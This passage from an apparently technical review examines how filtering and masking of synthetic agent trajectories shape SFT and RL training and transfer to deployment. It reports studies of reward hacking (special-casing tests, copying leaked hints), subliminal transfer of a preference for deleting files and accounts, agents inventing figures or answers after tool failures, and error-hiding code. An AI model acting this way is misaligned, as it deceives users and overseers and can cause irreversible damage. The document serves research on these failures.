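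Xu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with and without the rewriting. They also tested the trained model with the mechanism switched on and off, since it can repair errors during the test as well:

| Training and test | AIME24 | AIME25 | GPQA (science questions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RL with tools | 66.7% | 59.4% | 56.9% |
| The same, with half the learning rate | 66.9% | 63.3% | not given |
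| CLEANER, rewriting on during the test | 72.7% | 67.1% | 60.2% |
| CLEANER, rewriting off during the test | 72.1% | 64.6% | 59.8% |

The last row is the fairest measure of what the model learned. Compared with the better of the two ordinary versions, the gain is 5.2 points on AIME24 but only 1.3 on AIME25. The headline improvement of 7.7 points on AIME25 comes partly from a learning rate that worked poorly for the ordinary version and partly from help during the test.

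For a second model, Qwen2.5-7B, Xu and colleagues cleaned only 70% of the attempts and left the other 30% as they were, so that the model would keep its ability to debug. Its AIME24 score also rose, from 40.2% to 44.6%, but they don't report whether the mixture preserved the model's debugging ability.

They also tried to use the deleted errors by training the model to prefer each correction over the failed call it replaced. The model became slightly better at repairing code, but its overall success rate didn't improve, and training later collapsed. They suggest that many failed calls come from faulty reasoning earlier in the turn, so penalising only the call doesn't correct the cause. Masking by error message in SFT can have the same problem.

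### Removing attempts with empty turns

*SimpleTIR* (Xue, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) uses a format check to stop training from breaking down. The check looks for void turns, in which the model produces neither a complete block of code nor a final answer. If an attempt contains one, the loss on the whole attempt is masked, so it has no positive or negative effect.

The breakdown begins with tool replies, which can look very unlike the text in the model's original training. After these replies, the model starts to generate tokens to which it assigns very low probability, and the problem grows over the turns. GRPO multiplies each token's advantage by the ratio of its new probability to its old one. For failed attempts, this ratio has no upper limit. If a token's probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.01 between updates, the ratio is 100, and a few such tokens can dominate the update.

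Starting from the base model Qwen2.5-7B, with no SFT, training with the filter reached 50.5% on AIME24, while the same training without it peaked at 20.8% within 1,000 steps. Xue and colleagues also tried ending an attempt at the first void turn but still training on it, which gave 26.1%. VSearcher similarly ends an attempt at the first format failure during RL, but its model had SFT first, which tends to make RL more stable.

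The masking removes mostly failures, since void turns are rare in successful attempts. Resample-on-Correct, by contrast, is selective only among successes. The masking also keeps failed code if the block is complete, so ordinary errors and their repairs stay in the training data.

Excluding faulty attempts from training can make the fault more common, because the model gets no signal to stop. When Shang and colleagues excluded attempts that ran past the length limit, even more attempts ran past it, possibly because many were stuck in repetitive loops, so they went back to counting these attempts as failures. Their model had already learned tool use and formatting through SFT, while Xue and colleagues started from a base model. Masking may therefore be better when a fault could destabilise training, and a negative reward when training is already stable.

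### How the bias differs from that of SFT

The biggest difference is that RL also trains on failures. SFT on accepted runs never shows the model that an action led to failure, while GRPO makes that action less likely. But a binary reward doesn't distinguish between kinds of failure, so in the database example GRPO would still make working on the live data more likely. The attempts also come from the current model, so the errors in them change as it learns.

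Difficulty bias remains, but it now affects both ends of the range, because problems that the model always fails or always solves give GRPO no signal. Before their last stage of training, Shang and colleagues removed problems that the model solved in all eight attempts, which cut the set from 42,000 to 17,300. They had already removed many of the hardest candidates at the start. For most of the pool, they kept a problem only if Qwen3-32B reached the recorded answer at least twice in 16 attempts. This rule removes problems with wrong answer labels, but a sound problem that Qwen3-32B solves 5% of the time has only a 19% chance of passing.

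Recoveries still lose weight if the method prefers clean successes. Suppose 16 of 32 attempts succeed, 12 of them cleanly and 4 after recovering from a failed call. Of the 16 failures, 8 contain a failed call that the model never repaired. Because half of the attempts succeed, the advantages are +1 for successes and −1 for failures. Keeping a random half of the successes and a random half of the failures would retain, on average, 2 recoveries and 4 unrepaired errors. The failed calls would then have a total weight of $2 - 4 = -2$, and the repairs a weight of $+2$. If all the successes kept are clean instead, the failed calls have a weight of −4 and the repairs have none. The model learns more strongly to avoid the error and still learns which responses to it failed, but it gets no example of a successful repair.

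Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Tool Use via Fission-GRPO*, similarly criticize plain GRPO because a negative reward discourages a failed call but doesn't teach the model what to do instead. Their method adds an error message to each of the current model's failed calls and has the model make several new attempts from that point, which GRPO then compares with each other. When a mistake produces no error message, a second model that can see the correct call writes one. It has to describe the problem without giving away the answer, and human reviewers judged that 96% of its messages did so.

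They also measure recovery directly, as the share of tasks with at least one failed call that still end in success. On the multi-turn tasks of BFCL, a tool-use benchmark, Qwen3-8B averaged about 20%, while Claude Sonnet 4 exceeded 50%. The new method raised Qwen3-8B's recovery rate by 5.7 percentage points and its overall accuracy from 42.75% to 46.75%.

The papers on Resample-on-Correct, CLEANER and SimpleTIR don't test how often their trained models recover from errors. Shang and colleagues show one attempt in which their finished model reads a Python error, rewrites the code and reaches the right answer. The model can therefore still recover from an error, but one example is little evidence of how often it does. Xue and colleagues found error correction in 38.0% of the correct responses from their 32-billion-parameter model, compared with 25.8% for ReTool, a model that had SFT before RL.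 These percentages don't measure how often recovery succeeds, because they leave out failed attempts and a model that makes more errors has more to correct.

Even the recovery rate could mislead in a comparison of these methods. A model that no longer makes simple mistakes has only difficult ones to recover from, so its recovery rate could fall even if it is no worse at recovering. A better test would start the models from the same set of failed calls, as Hu and colleagues did with computer-use agents, and compare those trained with and without the preference for clean successes.

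## Faults that pass format and error checks

Format and error checks measure only the form of a run, whether a developer uses them to choose SFT data or to prefer clean rollouts in RL. They raise the share of well-formed runs. The share of runs with any other fault, such as an invented figure, rises if those runs pass more often than the rest, falls if they pass less often, and otherwise stays the same. Suppose an agent has to write a report from messy spreadsheets. In 90% of runs it reads the files, and 30% of those runs hit at least one error. In the other 10% it makes the figures up and never hits an error. A filter that removes every run with an error keeps 63% + 10% = 73% of all runs, and the share with invented figures rises from 10% to 13.7%.

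Something similar shows up in real agents. Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-R²*, trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on office work, first by SFT on Claude Opus 4.5's trajectories and then by RL against detailed grading criteria. They measured its behaviour on GDPval, a set of 220 professional tasks that end in a file such as a report or a spreadsheet:

| | Before training | After SFT | After RL |
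|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval score | 32.4% | 45.3% | 51.0% |
| Tool-call steps per task | 6.7 | 39.0 | 33.1 |
| Tool-call errors per task | 2.9 | 16.3 | 12.9 |
| Errors after which the agent wrote the file without fixing them | 55% | 16% | 11% |
| Files that the agent checked after writing | 0.5% | 91.7% | 95.8% |

The untrained model made the fewest errors and did the worst work, because it stopped looking at the files early and wrote something plausible. GameGo's limit of ten failed calls would keep the untrained model's average run and reject the average run of both trained versions. A limit on the share of failed calls would hardly separate the three versions, since each made about 40 errors per 100 steps. These measurements compare models and don't come from a filtered dataset, but a developer who pooled runs from all three and limited the number of errors would favour runs from the worst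 model.

Faults that pass format and error checks include wrong tool results that raise no error, right answers reached by shortcuts or leaked information, and tendencies visible only across many trajectories.

### Wrong results without an error message

A tool can run normally and return a wrong result. *RSure-Agent* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that was measuring the area of small vehicles in an aerial image. The tool that outlined the vehicles also outlined a swimming pool, so the agent got 507 square metres instead of about 34, with no error message.

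A study published in October 2026 counted such faults in 1,229 trajectories from three benchmarks for agents that analyse satellite and aerial images. It compared the tools' judgments and measurements with expert reference trajectories and known answers. An error counts as having reached the answer if the agent relied on the false result and gave a wrong final answer consistent with that result.

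| Benchmark | Tasks that depend on tool observations | Share of those with a wrong observation and no reported anomaly | Share of those in which the error reached the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| EarthBench | 88.7% | 22.7% | 82.0% |
| ThinkGeo | 91.7% | 41.3% | 91.5% |
| TerraLogic | 88.1% | 39.8% | 93.2% |

Multiplying across the rows shows that silent errors led to wrong answers in about 17%, 35% and 33% of all tasks. Image analysis is probably an unusually bad case, because its tools are models that can make mistakes, while a shell rarely lists a directory incorrectly. The agents also ran on GPT-5 and GPT-4o, which are now old.

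An outcome test with a reliable reference answer would reject every run in which the error made the final answer wrong. Without a reference answer, a format check and an error limit would keep all of these runs, and supervised fine-tuning (SFT) would train the student model to accept the false result and build on it.

Agents cope worse with plausible wrong values than with visible errors. *RITE* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 167 situations from nine e-commerce workflows. In each, the agent takes over partway through a task and reads a history that contains either the correct value from an earlier tool call, a plausible wrong value, or a visible failure. In one example of a wrong value, a tool gives a user's interest as blockchain instead of local sports because one football video mentioned blockchain. The three versions are otherwise identical, and the agent can call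 tools again to check.

Across ten recent models, the wrong value roughly halved task success compared with the correct value, and every model handled it worse than an open failure. Zhang and colleagues trace the losses to three points: agents often don't notice that the value may be wrong, those that notice don't always fetch it again, and those that fetch it again don't always carry the correction through to the answer. Adding a checker made agents notice and refetch more often but improved final success only a little. Hu and colleagues found the same gap between noticing and repairing in computer-use agents.

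An error limit therefore removes the failures that agents handle better and leaves the ones they handle worse. Under a zero-error rule, every tool reply in the training data looks successful, and the agent goes on to use nearly all of them. A student model could well learn to trust tools too much. This is an inference, since neither project compared agents trained on filtered data with agents trained on unfiltered data.

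### Right answers reached the wrong way

The agent with the date bug could have made its test pass by adding a line that treats 29 February 2024 as a special case. Such a run might take three turns with no errors. A zero-error rule would keep it and discard the real fix, which took five turns and included two errors.

Some shortcuts also hide the errors that a filter checks for. Pan and colleagues searched for code that catches any error while writing a file and continues with a default value. It appeared in 4.1% of the tasks in which the SFT model wrote a file and in 0.9% after RL. In one example, Gemini 2.5 Pro replaced measurements it couldn't read with blanks and delivered a report with empty charts. They also found placeholder text in 12.5% of the untrained model's files and 5.7% of the RL model's. The rate in files written by human experts was also 5.7%, so a simple search for such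 text also flags some sound work.

Leaked answers are harder to spot, because a run that copies one can look like a run that works it out. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) defines a hack as a response that earns the reward while the loophole exists but fails once someone removes it. A small Qwen model trained on mathematics with a hint in the prompt learned to copy the hint, and it failed when the hint was missing or wrong. A developer can apply the same idea to kept runs, which for the date bug would mean also testing the repaired code on 29 February 2028.

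Removing cheating runs works when a developer can identify them. *Countdown-Code* (2026) used the true reward to filter them out of the SFT data. After subsequent RL, the model cheated less than 20% of the time and kept its ability to do the task honestly. Tao and colleagues also raised their score slightly by removing cheating runs from bug-fixing data.

### More cheating from data without cheats

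Removing every cheat doesn't always prevent cheating, as ariana_azarbal, vgillioz and TurnTrout (2025), in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, showed with GPT-4o-mini. They gave the model simple programming problems along with test cases, one of which was wrong. The only way to pass all the tests was to write a special case for the wrong one, which counts as a hack. The experiment had three steps:

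1. Generate solutions with a system prompt that tells the model to pass the tests even if this takes special cases, because it won't get a reward otherwise. Under this prompt, 28% of solutions were hacks.
2. Sample ten solutions per problem, choose ones that aren't hacks, and filter out any hacks that remain. This left 146 examples, which the researchers also inspected by hand.
3. Fine-tune the model on these examples with the system prompt removed.

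On new problems of the same kind, the fine-tuned model hacked significantly more often than the original. The effect was reportedly nearly as large as that of ordinary training on nothing but hacks. A reader objected that this comparison overstates the effect, because the ordinary training left the hack-encouraging prompt in place, which presumably taught the model to hack only when told to. Training on the same honest solutions with the prompt left in, which is the more important control, lowered the hack rate, so the harm came from removing the prompt rather than from a failure of the filter.

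The reasoning before each solution probably explains this. Although the solutions were honest, 50% of the reasoning mentioned the test cases, 32% stated an intention to pass them, and 20% pointed out that one of them was wrong. Training without the prompt teaches the model to reason this way without being asked.

This can outweigh the effect of the honest endings, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose the model hacks in 30% of runs where it thinks about passing the tests and in 2% of other runs. Without the special prompt, it thinks about the tests in 5% of runs, so it hacks in 3.4% overall. With the prompt, it thinks about them in 60% of runs. After the hacks are removed, 52% of the remaining runs still contain such thoughts. A student that learns only the habit of thinking about the tests from these runs would hack in 16.5% of its own. The honest endings should also make the student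 less likely to hack when it has these thoughts, but unless they cut the 30% rate by about 85%, it will still hack in more than 3.4% of runs.

A student that imitated the data exactly would never hack. So the effect occurs only if brief training changes how the model reasons more than how it acts on its reasoning, which is plausible with 146 examples. Longer training might reverse the effect. The explanation also fits the results from other OpenAI models trained on the same examples. GPT-4o hacked more afterwards. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already hacked a lot, hacked less, probably because they had little to learn about considering hacks and more to learn from the honest endings. Every model still hacked more after this training than after training with the prompt left in.

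Another reader suggested that the filter had removed the problems that invite hacking and kept those where the model talks about hacking but has no good way to do it. Sampling ten solutions per problem makes this less likely, since a problem that the model hacks 80% of the time still has an 89% chance of yielding at least one honest solution. *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* doesn't include training on the solutions without the reasoning, which would be a good test of the main explanation. The evidence comes from one small programming dataset and a multiple-choice version of it, and the researchers think the effect is almost certainly not why leading models cheat today.

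This still matters for trajectory pipelines because they often generate runs with a prompt that they later delete. STaR and CUA-Recovery, for example, delete a hint, and the student learns to work without it. If the deleted prompt stressed passing the tests above all else, the student could learn that priority too.

### Tendencies that no single trajectory shows

A reader can find the suspicious reasoning in the reward-hacking data, but a model can also pick up a trait from data that shows no visible sign of it. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues gave a teacher model a trait, such as a love of owls, and had it continue lists of random numbers. They removed any output that contained something other than correctly formatted numbers. A student model trained on the remaining lists then named owls as its favourite animal more often. They reported similar results for code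 and written reasoning, and for misaligned behaviour as well as harmless preferences.

The effect appeared mainly when teacher and student shared a base model. This suggests that the trait slightly changes which numbers that model tends to produce, and that a copy of the model acquires the trait by learning those tendencies, so the link between the numbers and "owl" is specific to the model. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) tested three animals with OLMo as the teacher and Qwen as the student, then with the roles reversed, and found no transfer in either case.

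Later work confirms the effect but shows that it is uneven. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) reproduced it with open models and also tested politicians. A Qwen student trained on ordinary number lists named Donald Trump in about 0.06% of answers, while one trained on lists from a teacher told to love Trump named him in about 78%. For dogs, elephants and tigers, however, the effect on Qwen was reversed, and Ministral showed almost no effect for anything tested. A simple classifier trained to tell a panda-loving teacher's lists from ordinary ones scored 0.53, where 0.5 is chance, so a filter that reads one list at a time would have little basis for telling them apart.

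The strongest challenge comes from *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026), which reports that in open models the effect rises and then falls with the number of parameters that LoRA adds, and disappears when training changes all of the model's own parameters. The effect also depends on the prompt. An untrained Qwen model said "wolf" in 8.9% of answers. After training on lists from a teacher model that favored wolves, the student said it in 50.4% of answers when tested with the system prompt used in training, and in 12.9% when tested without a system prompt.

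*Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) has since found transfer in eight new kinds of training task and gives a method for identifying and preventing it. But it also used LoRA, so it doesn't answer the objection. The original results with GPT-4.1 don't answer it either, because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) provide the closest evidence for agents in *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*. They trained a Llama teacher to prefer deleting files and accounts over reversible actions such as archiving. The teacher then produced 400 trajectories on safe tasks that required no deletion, and a filter discarded any trajectory that named a destructive tool or matched one of 25 patterns such as "remove" or "wipe". Students trained on the rest chose a destructive action first in 35.5% of ambiguous tasks,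 compared with 1.2% for the original model. When agents could investigate first and their actions had effects, 33.9% of the students' runs destroyed something, compared with 6.4% of the original model's.

The three students in the main experiment ranged from 8.8% to 59.8%, so the average is rough. Part of the rise also comes from training on a teacher's short plans, whatever the teacher prefers. A control teacher, trained on the same tasks with reversible actions, separates this general effect from the effect of the teacher's preference. When agents could investigate before acting, the general effect disappeared but the effect of the preference remained. The students' rate also rose on average when a Qwen model learned from the Llama teacher, so a shared base model may not explain the whole rise.

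Dang and colleagues found that an AI auditor checking each trajectory didn't prevent the transfer. But a developer would have seen from the acceptance rates alone that something was wrong with the biased teachers. The filter kept only 64, 245 and 127 of the 400 trajectories from each biased teacher, compared with at least 397 of the 400 from each control.

The risk of hidden transfer depends on the pipeline. Marathoner and many others train a Qwen student on trajectories from another company's model, and the evidence for truly hidden transfer in that setting is weak. Models trained on their own attempts, however, always share a base with their teacher. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that a judge's hidden preference can also reach a model during RL with GRPO through the scores alone, but detected no transfer when the judge was built on a different model.

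### Safety classifiers trained on clear cases

Developers also use synthetic trajectories to train guard models, which classify an agent's run as safe or unsafe. One example, *AgentDoG* (2026) from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, describes its quality control in detail. Its pipeline first sets a source of risk, a way for the agent to fail, a type of harm, and whether the agent will avoid the danger. Language models then write the whole run, including the tool replies.

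Quality control has two layers. Fixed rules first check that turns are complete and in order, that tool names exist, and that arguments parse. Then a language model, helped by further rules, checks that the run matches its planned labels. A run labelled unsafe must show the agent going wrong after the danger appears, and the harm, or a clear path to it, must trace back to the agent's decisions. Of more than 100,000 runs, about 52% pass both layers.

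A check that requires clear, attributable harm seems bound to exclude some ambiguous cases. For example, an agent might pay an invoice without confirming the account number, which happens to be right. A person reviewing the run would want a warning, even though no harm followed. If the plan called for an unsafe run, this one would probably fail the check and be left out of the guard model's training data.

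There is little direct evidence for this. AgentDoG lists the reasons for rejection, such as broken turns and mismatched labels, but not how many runs failed for lack of clear harm. Its test set, ATBench, comes from a similar pipeline, and four language models disagreed on whether 227 of its 500 runs were safe. So many difficult cases survive, although models can also disagree because some are poor judges. For those 227 runs, human reviewers accepted an unsafe label only if observable evidence supported it, not on the agent's intent alone.

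Another benchmark provides better evidence that requiring agreement removes disputed cases. In *HINTBench* (2026), Wang, Hou and colleagues had three people review 1,147 synthetic runs of agents that go wrong without any attacker. They kept only the runs that all three accepted, which excluded 331 runs (29%) on which the reviewers disagreed. They also left out ordinary bugs without serious consequences. These choices make the labels reliable, but a guard model trained or tested only on agreed cases may do worse on the disputed ones it will meet in use. To check this, a developer could keep the disputed runs in a separate set with all three verdicts.

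### How much judges and process checks catch

Developers rarely rely on format and error checks alone, and model judges can read a run for honesty and care, but they make mistakes. In AgentDoG's tests, GPT-5.2 correctly labelled runs as safe or unsafe 90.8% of the time on the benchmark R-Judge and 77.4% of the time on ASSE-Safety. On HINTBench, whose runs are much longer, Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached an F1 score of 80.3 out of 100, averaged over safe and risky runs. F1 combines the share of cases a judge finds with the share of its findings that are right. Both models are now old, so current judges may do better.

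Accuracy at this level is useful. Suppose 10% of runs are unsafe, and a judge catches 80% of them but also flags 20% of the sound ones. Rejecting every flagged run cuts the unsafe share to 2.7%. But if the sound runs it rejects are mostly long or unusual, the judge adds its own selection bias.

Judges are much worse at finding where a run went wrong. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to locate each risky step in HINTBench to within three steps and name the exact type of fault, its score fell to 36.1. Masking requires this ability, and the critic that Slinko and colleagues used for masking had a similar weakness.

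Process checks can help when a judge has too little evidence. Liu and colleagues require each tool to return its intermediate work with its result, such as the outline it drew on the image. A verifier compares this work with the image and the tool's past record on similar tasks, then accepts the result, requests more evidence or rejects it. This cut the share of silent errors that reached the final answer by 21 to 26 percentage points. Some of Pan and colleagues' measures are even easier to run, since a program can check whether an agent reopened its file or wrote it immediately after an error it hadn't fixed.

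A judge that reads one run at a time is least useful for detecting weak tendencies spread across many runs, such as the preference for working on live databases. To find these tendencies, a developer has to compare whole datasets, including the rejected runs, or train a small student model and test how it behaves.

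## How filtered training carries over to deployment

Once deployed, an agent meets conditions that its training data lacked. The filter removed some of them from the generated runs, and others never occurred in those runs. A developer can recover what the filter removed by loosening the acceptance rule or masking faulty turns, but has to generate new data for the rest.

| What changes in use | The filter's part in the gap |
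|---|---|
| Another harness or tool schema | Usually none, because the gap comes from generating runs in one harness. A zero-error rule widens it by removing runs in which an agent corrects a rejected call. |
| Tools that fail or time out | It causes the gap if such failures occurred during generation and the rule removed them. It has no part if the simulated tools never failed. |
| Longer sessions | It widens the gap, since error limits and step limits favour short runs. |
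| Vague or impossible requests | It causes part of the gap. A success filter discards runs in which the agent rightly refused, unless the outcome test counts a refusal as success. |
| Requests that change midway | Usually none, because most generated tasks have one fixed instruction. |
| Real users instead of simulated ones | Mostly none. |
| Another provider of the same model | None. |

Most of these entries follow from how the pipelines work, and the experimental evidence for them is uneven. It is weakest for real users, because none of the agent tests below includes them. A simulated user is a language model told what to ask for. Its requests are probably more complete than a person's, and it doesn't edit the agent's files or return the next day with a different plan. An acceptance rule can't add such behaviour to the data, but a success filter can remove the conversations closest to it,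 in which an unclear request led the agent to fail.

### Unfamiliar harnesses

In *DCAS*, Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan (2026) moved coding models between four harnesses. Developers have collected most public training runs in OpenHands, an open-source harness. OpenCode is a terminal agent that works with many models, and mini-swe-agent is a program of about 100 lines that offers only a shell. The table shows the share of SWE-Bench Verified tasks solved by Qwen3-32B and by three models fine-tuned from it, including SWE-Lego from Tao and colleagues. The fine-tuned models' OpenHands scores are published figures, and the other scores come from new runs.

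| Model | OpenHands | Claude Code | OpenCode | mini-swe-agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 29.0% | 23.2% | 18.4% | 8.0% |
| SWE-Lego | 52.6% | 44.2% | 8.4% | 37.6% |
| SERA | 54.2% | 33.4% | 35.8% | 26.4% |
| Nex-N1 | 50.5% | 50.8% | 26.2% | 15.6% |

Thangarajah and colleagues attribute the gap to fine-tuning, because the fine-tuned models' scores vary more across harnesses than the original model's. The variation is larger in percentage points, but the original model loses 72% of its score when moved from OpenHands to mini-swe-agent, while SWE-Lego loses 29%. Outside OpenHands, the fine-tuned models beat the original in eight of nine comparisons. Most of what they learned therefore seems to carry over in part, and some of the drop comes from harnesses that are harder for all of these models.

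The exception is SWE-Lego in OpenCode, where the harness couldn't parse the model's tool calls and most runs contained no usable action. The filter probably didn't cause this, since the model would have learned the same call format from unfiltered OpenHands runs.

A model trained on several harnesses can still do much worse in some harnesses than in others. Nex-N1 was trained on runs in many formats and did as well in Claude Code as in OpenHands, but its score fell by about half in OpenCode and by more in mini-swe-agent. Training in Marathoner's three harnesses may likewise prepare its student only for those three. Filtered data can still teach skills that transfer to new harnesses. Thangarajah and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 576 successful Claude Code runs that each began with a written plan, and the model improved in harnesses it hadn't trained in.

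RL doesn't remove the dependence on the harness either. *Harness-S* (2026) trains a model on tasks that it failed in its usual harness but solved in a variant of it. The trained model still beat other methods in Claude Code and OpenClaw, but it scored lower there than in its training harness. In *Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model* (2026), the harness gains new tools and automatic checks while the model trains. Removing these at deployment lowered the success rate by up to 7.7 percentage points.

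### Unfamiliar tool schemas

A harness change alters many things at once, so *Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents* (Liu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) changed only the tool schema. They rewrote the same tools in up to 32 ways and checked that each version could carry out the same actions. Across eleven models and 2,748 tasks, success rates ranged from 0% to 97% depending on the schema. For two recent closed models, success rates each varied by 32 percentage points.

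For Qwen3-4B, three of the hardest versions were:

- a merged schema, which puts all the functions of one domain into a single tool and selects between them with an argument
- a transaction schema, in which the agent opens a transaction, writes the arguments one call at a time and then commits
- a discovery schema, in which the agent has to ask for the available functions before it calls one

Liu and colleagues then trained the model on 2,000 requests, either with the original schema alone or rotating between seven versions that included it:

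| Schema in the test | No training | SFT, original schema | SFT, seven schemas | RL, original schema | RL, seven schemas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 77% | 79% | 69% | 82% | 81% |
| Merged | 36% | 47% | 70% | 47% | 79% |
| Transaction | 28% | 18% | 51% | 30% | 62% |
| Discovery | 7% | 2% | 74% | 13% | 75% |

The model trained on the original schema did poorly on the other three, and SFT made it worse on two of them. Training on seven schemas fixed its performance on all three, but the benefit carried over only to new combinations of changes it had seen, not to new kinds of change. SFT also lowered its score on the original schema by 8 points, while RL did not.

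The filter can't be the main cause of this gap, because the untrained model already has it. But errors do seem to matter for closing the gap, since RL fixed the hard schemas only when the environment rejected invalid calls. On the merged schema, untrained models typically kept calling the old tool names, had those calls rejected and got stuck. A zero-error rule would remove any run in which an agent made that mistake and then found the right name.

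Format also affects models that nobody has trained for the test. *Natural Language Tools* (2025) reports that ten models chose the right tools 69.1% of the time when they had to write JSON and 87.5% when they could answer in plain language.

### Agents that overfit their training environments

Fu, He and colleagues (2025), in *AgentRefine*, tested a trained agent in entirely new environments. They trained Llama-3-8B on Agent-FLAN, a dataset that builds on AgentTuning and includes the household tasks of ALFWorld. The agent solved 67.2% of ALFWorld tasks, compared with 22.4% for Meta's instruction-tuned version of the model. It did worse than Meta's version in the new environments, solving 25.0% against 45.5% on BabyAI, a set of simple grid worlds, and 1.1% against 7.8% on the science tasks of SciWorld. Meta's version had much more general training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect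 of training on Agent-FLAN.

The agent also depended on details of ALFWorld that shouldn't matter. Listing the available actions in a different order hurt its performance. In new environments, it often made formatting errors and then repeated a failed action regardless of the environment's feedback.

Fu and colleagues traced this to training only on correct runs, which teaches a model to memorise what to do after each observation. The filter for their own data is close to the opposite of a zero-error rule. GPT-4o invents an environment and plays both the agent and the world, and it must start again if a finished run contains fewer than two corrected errors. The training loss excludes the faulty turns.

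They compared three versions of this data, each with 8,000 examples, in five environments that none of the versions included. The scores are progress rates, which give credit for the intermediate goals that an agent reaches:

| Training data | ALFWorld | BabyAI | SciWorld | PDDL (planning puzzles) | Jericho (text games) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected errors, faulty turns masked | 61.5% | 51.7% | 33.1% | 37.4% | 26.2% |
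| No errors | 65.2% | 43.1% | 21.3% | 32.5% | 13.8% |
| Corrected errors, nothing masked | 43.9% | 31.6% | 19.0% | 28.3% | 18.4% |

The most direct evidence that error-free data transfer less well comes from an experiment in which GPT-4o wrote new runs without errors. Training on these runs instead of runs with errors made little difference on ALFWorld but lowered the other four scores by 5 to 12 points. The experiment doesn't quite test filtering, because a filter would have discarded the runs with errors, which would also have changed the mix of tasks.

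The bottom row suggests that simply loosening the filter can hurt performance. Training on the faulty turns as well gave lower scores than training on error-free data in four of the five environments. TermiGen's student did better with injected errors than without, so unmasked errors aren't always this harmful, but AgentRefine's results strongly support masking them.

### Failing tools and impossible requests

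Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on clean, successful runs of simple map searches and calculations, and then changed the environment in four ways:

- A tool kept its familiar name, but its new description forbade using it.
- A tool replied that it was obsolete and named a replacement.
- Two tools swapped their order, so that the agent needed the second one's output before it could call the first.
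- A necessary tool failed for good, with no alternative, so the right response was to say that the task couldn't be done.

The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, from the unchanged environment. For the broken tool, it shows how often the agent correctly refused.

| Training | Forbidden tool | Obsolete tool | Swapped order | Refused when the tool was broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
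| None | −29.8 | −8.5 | −8.5 | 12.2% |
| SFT on clean runs | −50.4 | −45.3 | −28.0 | 0.2% |
| SFT with 30% altered runs | −4.1 | −5.3 | −9.8 | 99.6% |

The untrained model lost less accuracy partly because it started with less. This difference in starting accuracy doesn't affect refusal rates, and clean training almost eliminated refusals. When a tool returned a message naming its replacement, the trained agent often treated the message as a successful result and invented the rest.

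Adding altered runs to the training data repaired most of the damage, but each kind of alteration helped mainly with its own kind of problem. Runs with unexpected tool replies cut the loss on obsolete tools to 3.2 points but left refusals at 1.7%. Runs that ended in a justified refusal raised refusals to 99.2% but left a loss of 36.5 points on obsolete tools. Liu and colleagues found much the same with schemas, where training fixed failures caused by the changes it covered and by few others.

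An agent trained with RL adapted better to obsolete tools, but it also failed to refuse. It usually reported that the broken tool had failed and then made up an answer. Lv and colleagues think this happened because every training task had a solution, so only an answer could earn a reward. A success filter also leaves only solvable tasks in SFT data, since an impossible task never produces an accepted run. Both agents also lost accuracy when requests were vague or contained irrelevant detail.

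The tasks were easy and the model was small and old, so the exact numbers won't apply to current agents. Temporary failures need a different response from permanent ones, and agents can mistake either kind for the other. In one example from *AgentRobustBench* (2026), an agent requested an account balance, the call timed out, and the agent asked the user to supply the information again instead of retrying.

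### The same model at different providers

Even if the harness and the tools stay the same, the software that runs the model may change. Moonshot AI publishes a test that sends the same requests to different providers of its Kimi models and measures whether the model calls a tool when it should and whether the arguments match the schema. Moonshot AI's *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* (2025) reports that Kimi K2 performs inconsistently across providers. The company's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, released with the later Kimi K2.6, reports widespread differences between its own service and others and traces many complaints to wrong sampling settings. Moonshot sells access to its models, so it has an interest in this comparison.

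An engineer working with vLLM, a widely used open-source program for running models, repeated the test independently. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* gives these results for about 4,000 requests:

| Where Kimi K2 ran | Tool calls | Valid tool calls | Share valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot's own service | 1,286 | 1,286 | 100% |
| vLLM, at first | 248 | 218 | 88% |
| vLLM, after fixes | 1,325 | 1,007 | 76% |

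At first, vLLM left out the marker that tells the model to begin its reply, so in most cases the model continued the text and never called a tool. After the fixes, the number of valid calls more than quadrupled, but the share of calls that were valid fell. A developer who tracked only that share would have thought the fixes made things worse.

Many of the remaining errors were calls to tools that the request didn't offer, such as an image generator mentioned earlier in the conversation. Moonshot's service prevents these with constrained decoding, which blocks tokens that would spell the name of an unavailable tool. The perfect score in the top row therefore depends on both the model and its server.

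A developer may generate runs through a service that prevents or repairs bad calls. The format check then finds almost nothing to remove, and the data contain no examples of correcting an invented tool name. If the student later runs on software without these protections, it can make that error without having been trained on examples of correcting it. The acceptance rule did not cause this gap, and a developer can't detect it from the acceptance rate.

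Records of real use suggest that such differences are common. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, studied requests sent through the AI Ping platform in the last quarter of 2025. Providers of the same open model differed in the context length they accepted, the request formats they supported and how they reported errors. A shorter context limit can end a long session that would have succeeded with another provider. Customers also kept using older models after newer ones came out, so an agent may stay in service long after the tools around it have changed.

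### When errors become unrecoverable

Errors have more time to do damage in longer sessions. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) traced how this happens in command-line runs on Terminal-Bench by seven leading models of the time in three harnesses. Annotators examined 1,184 failed runs and 610 successful ones. For each failed run, they marked the decisive error, after which the agent never got back on course, and the first visible sign of trouble.

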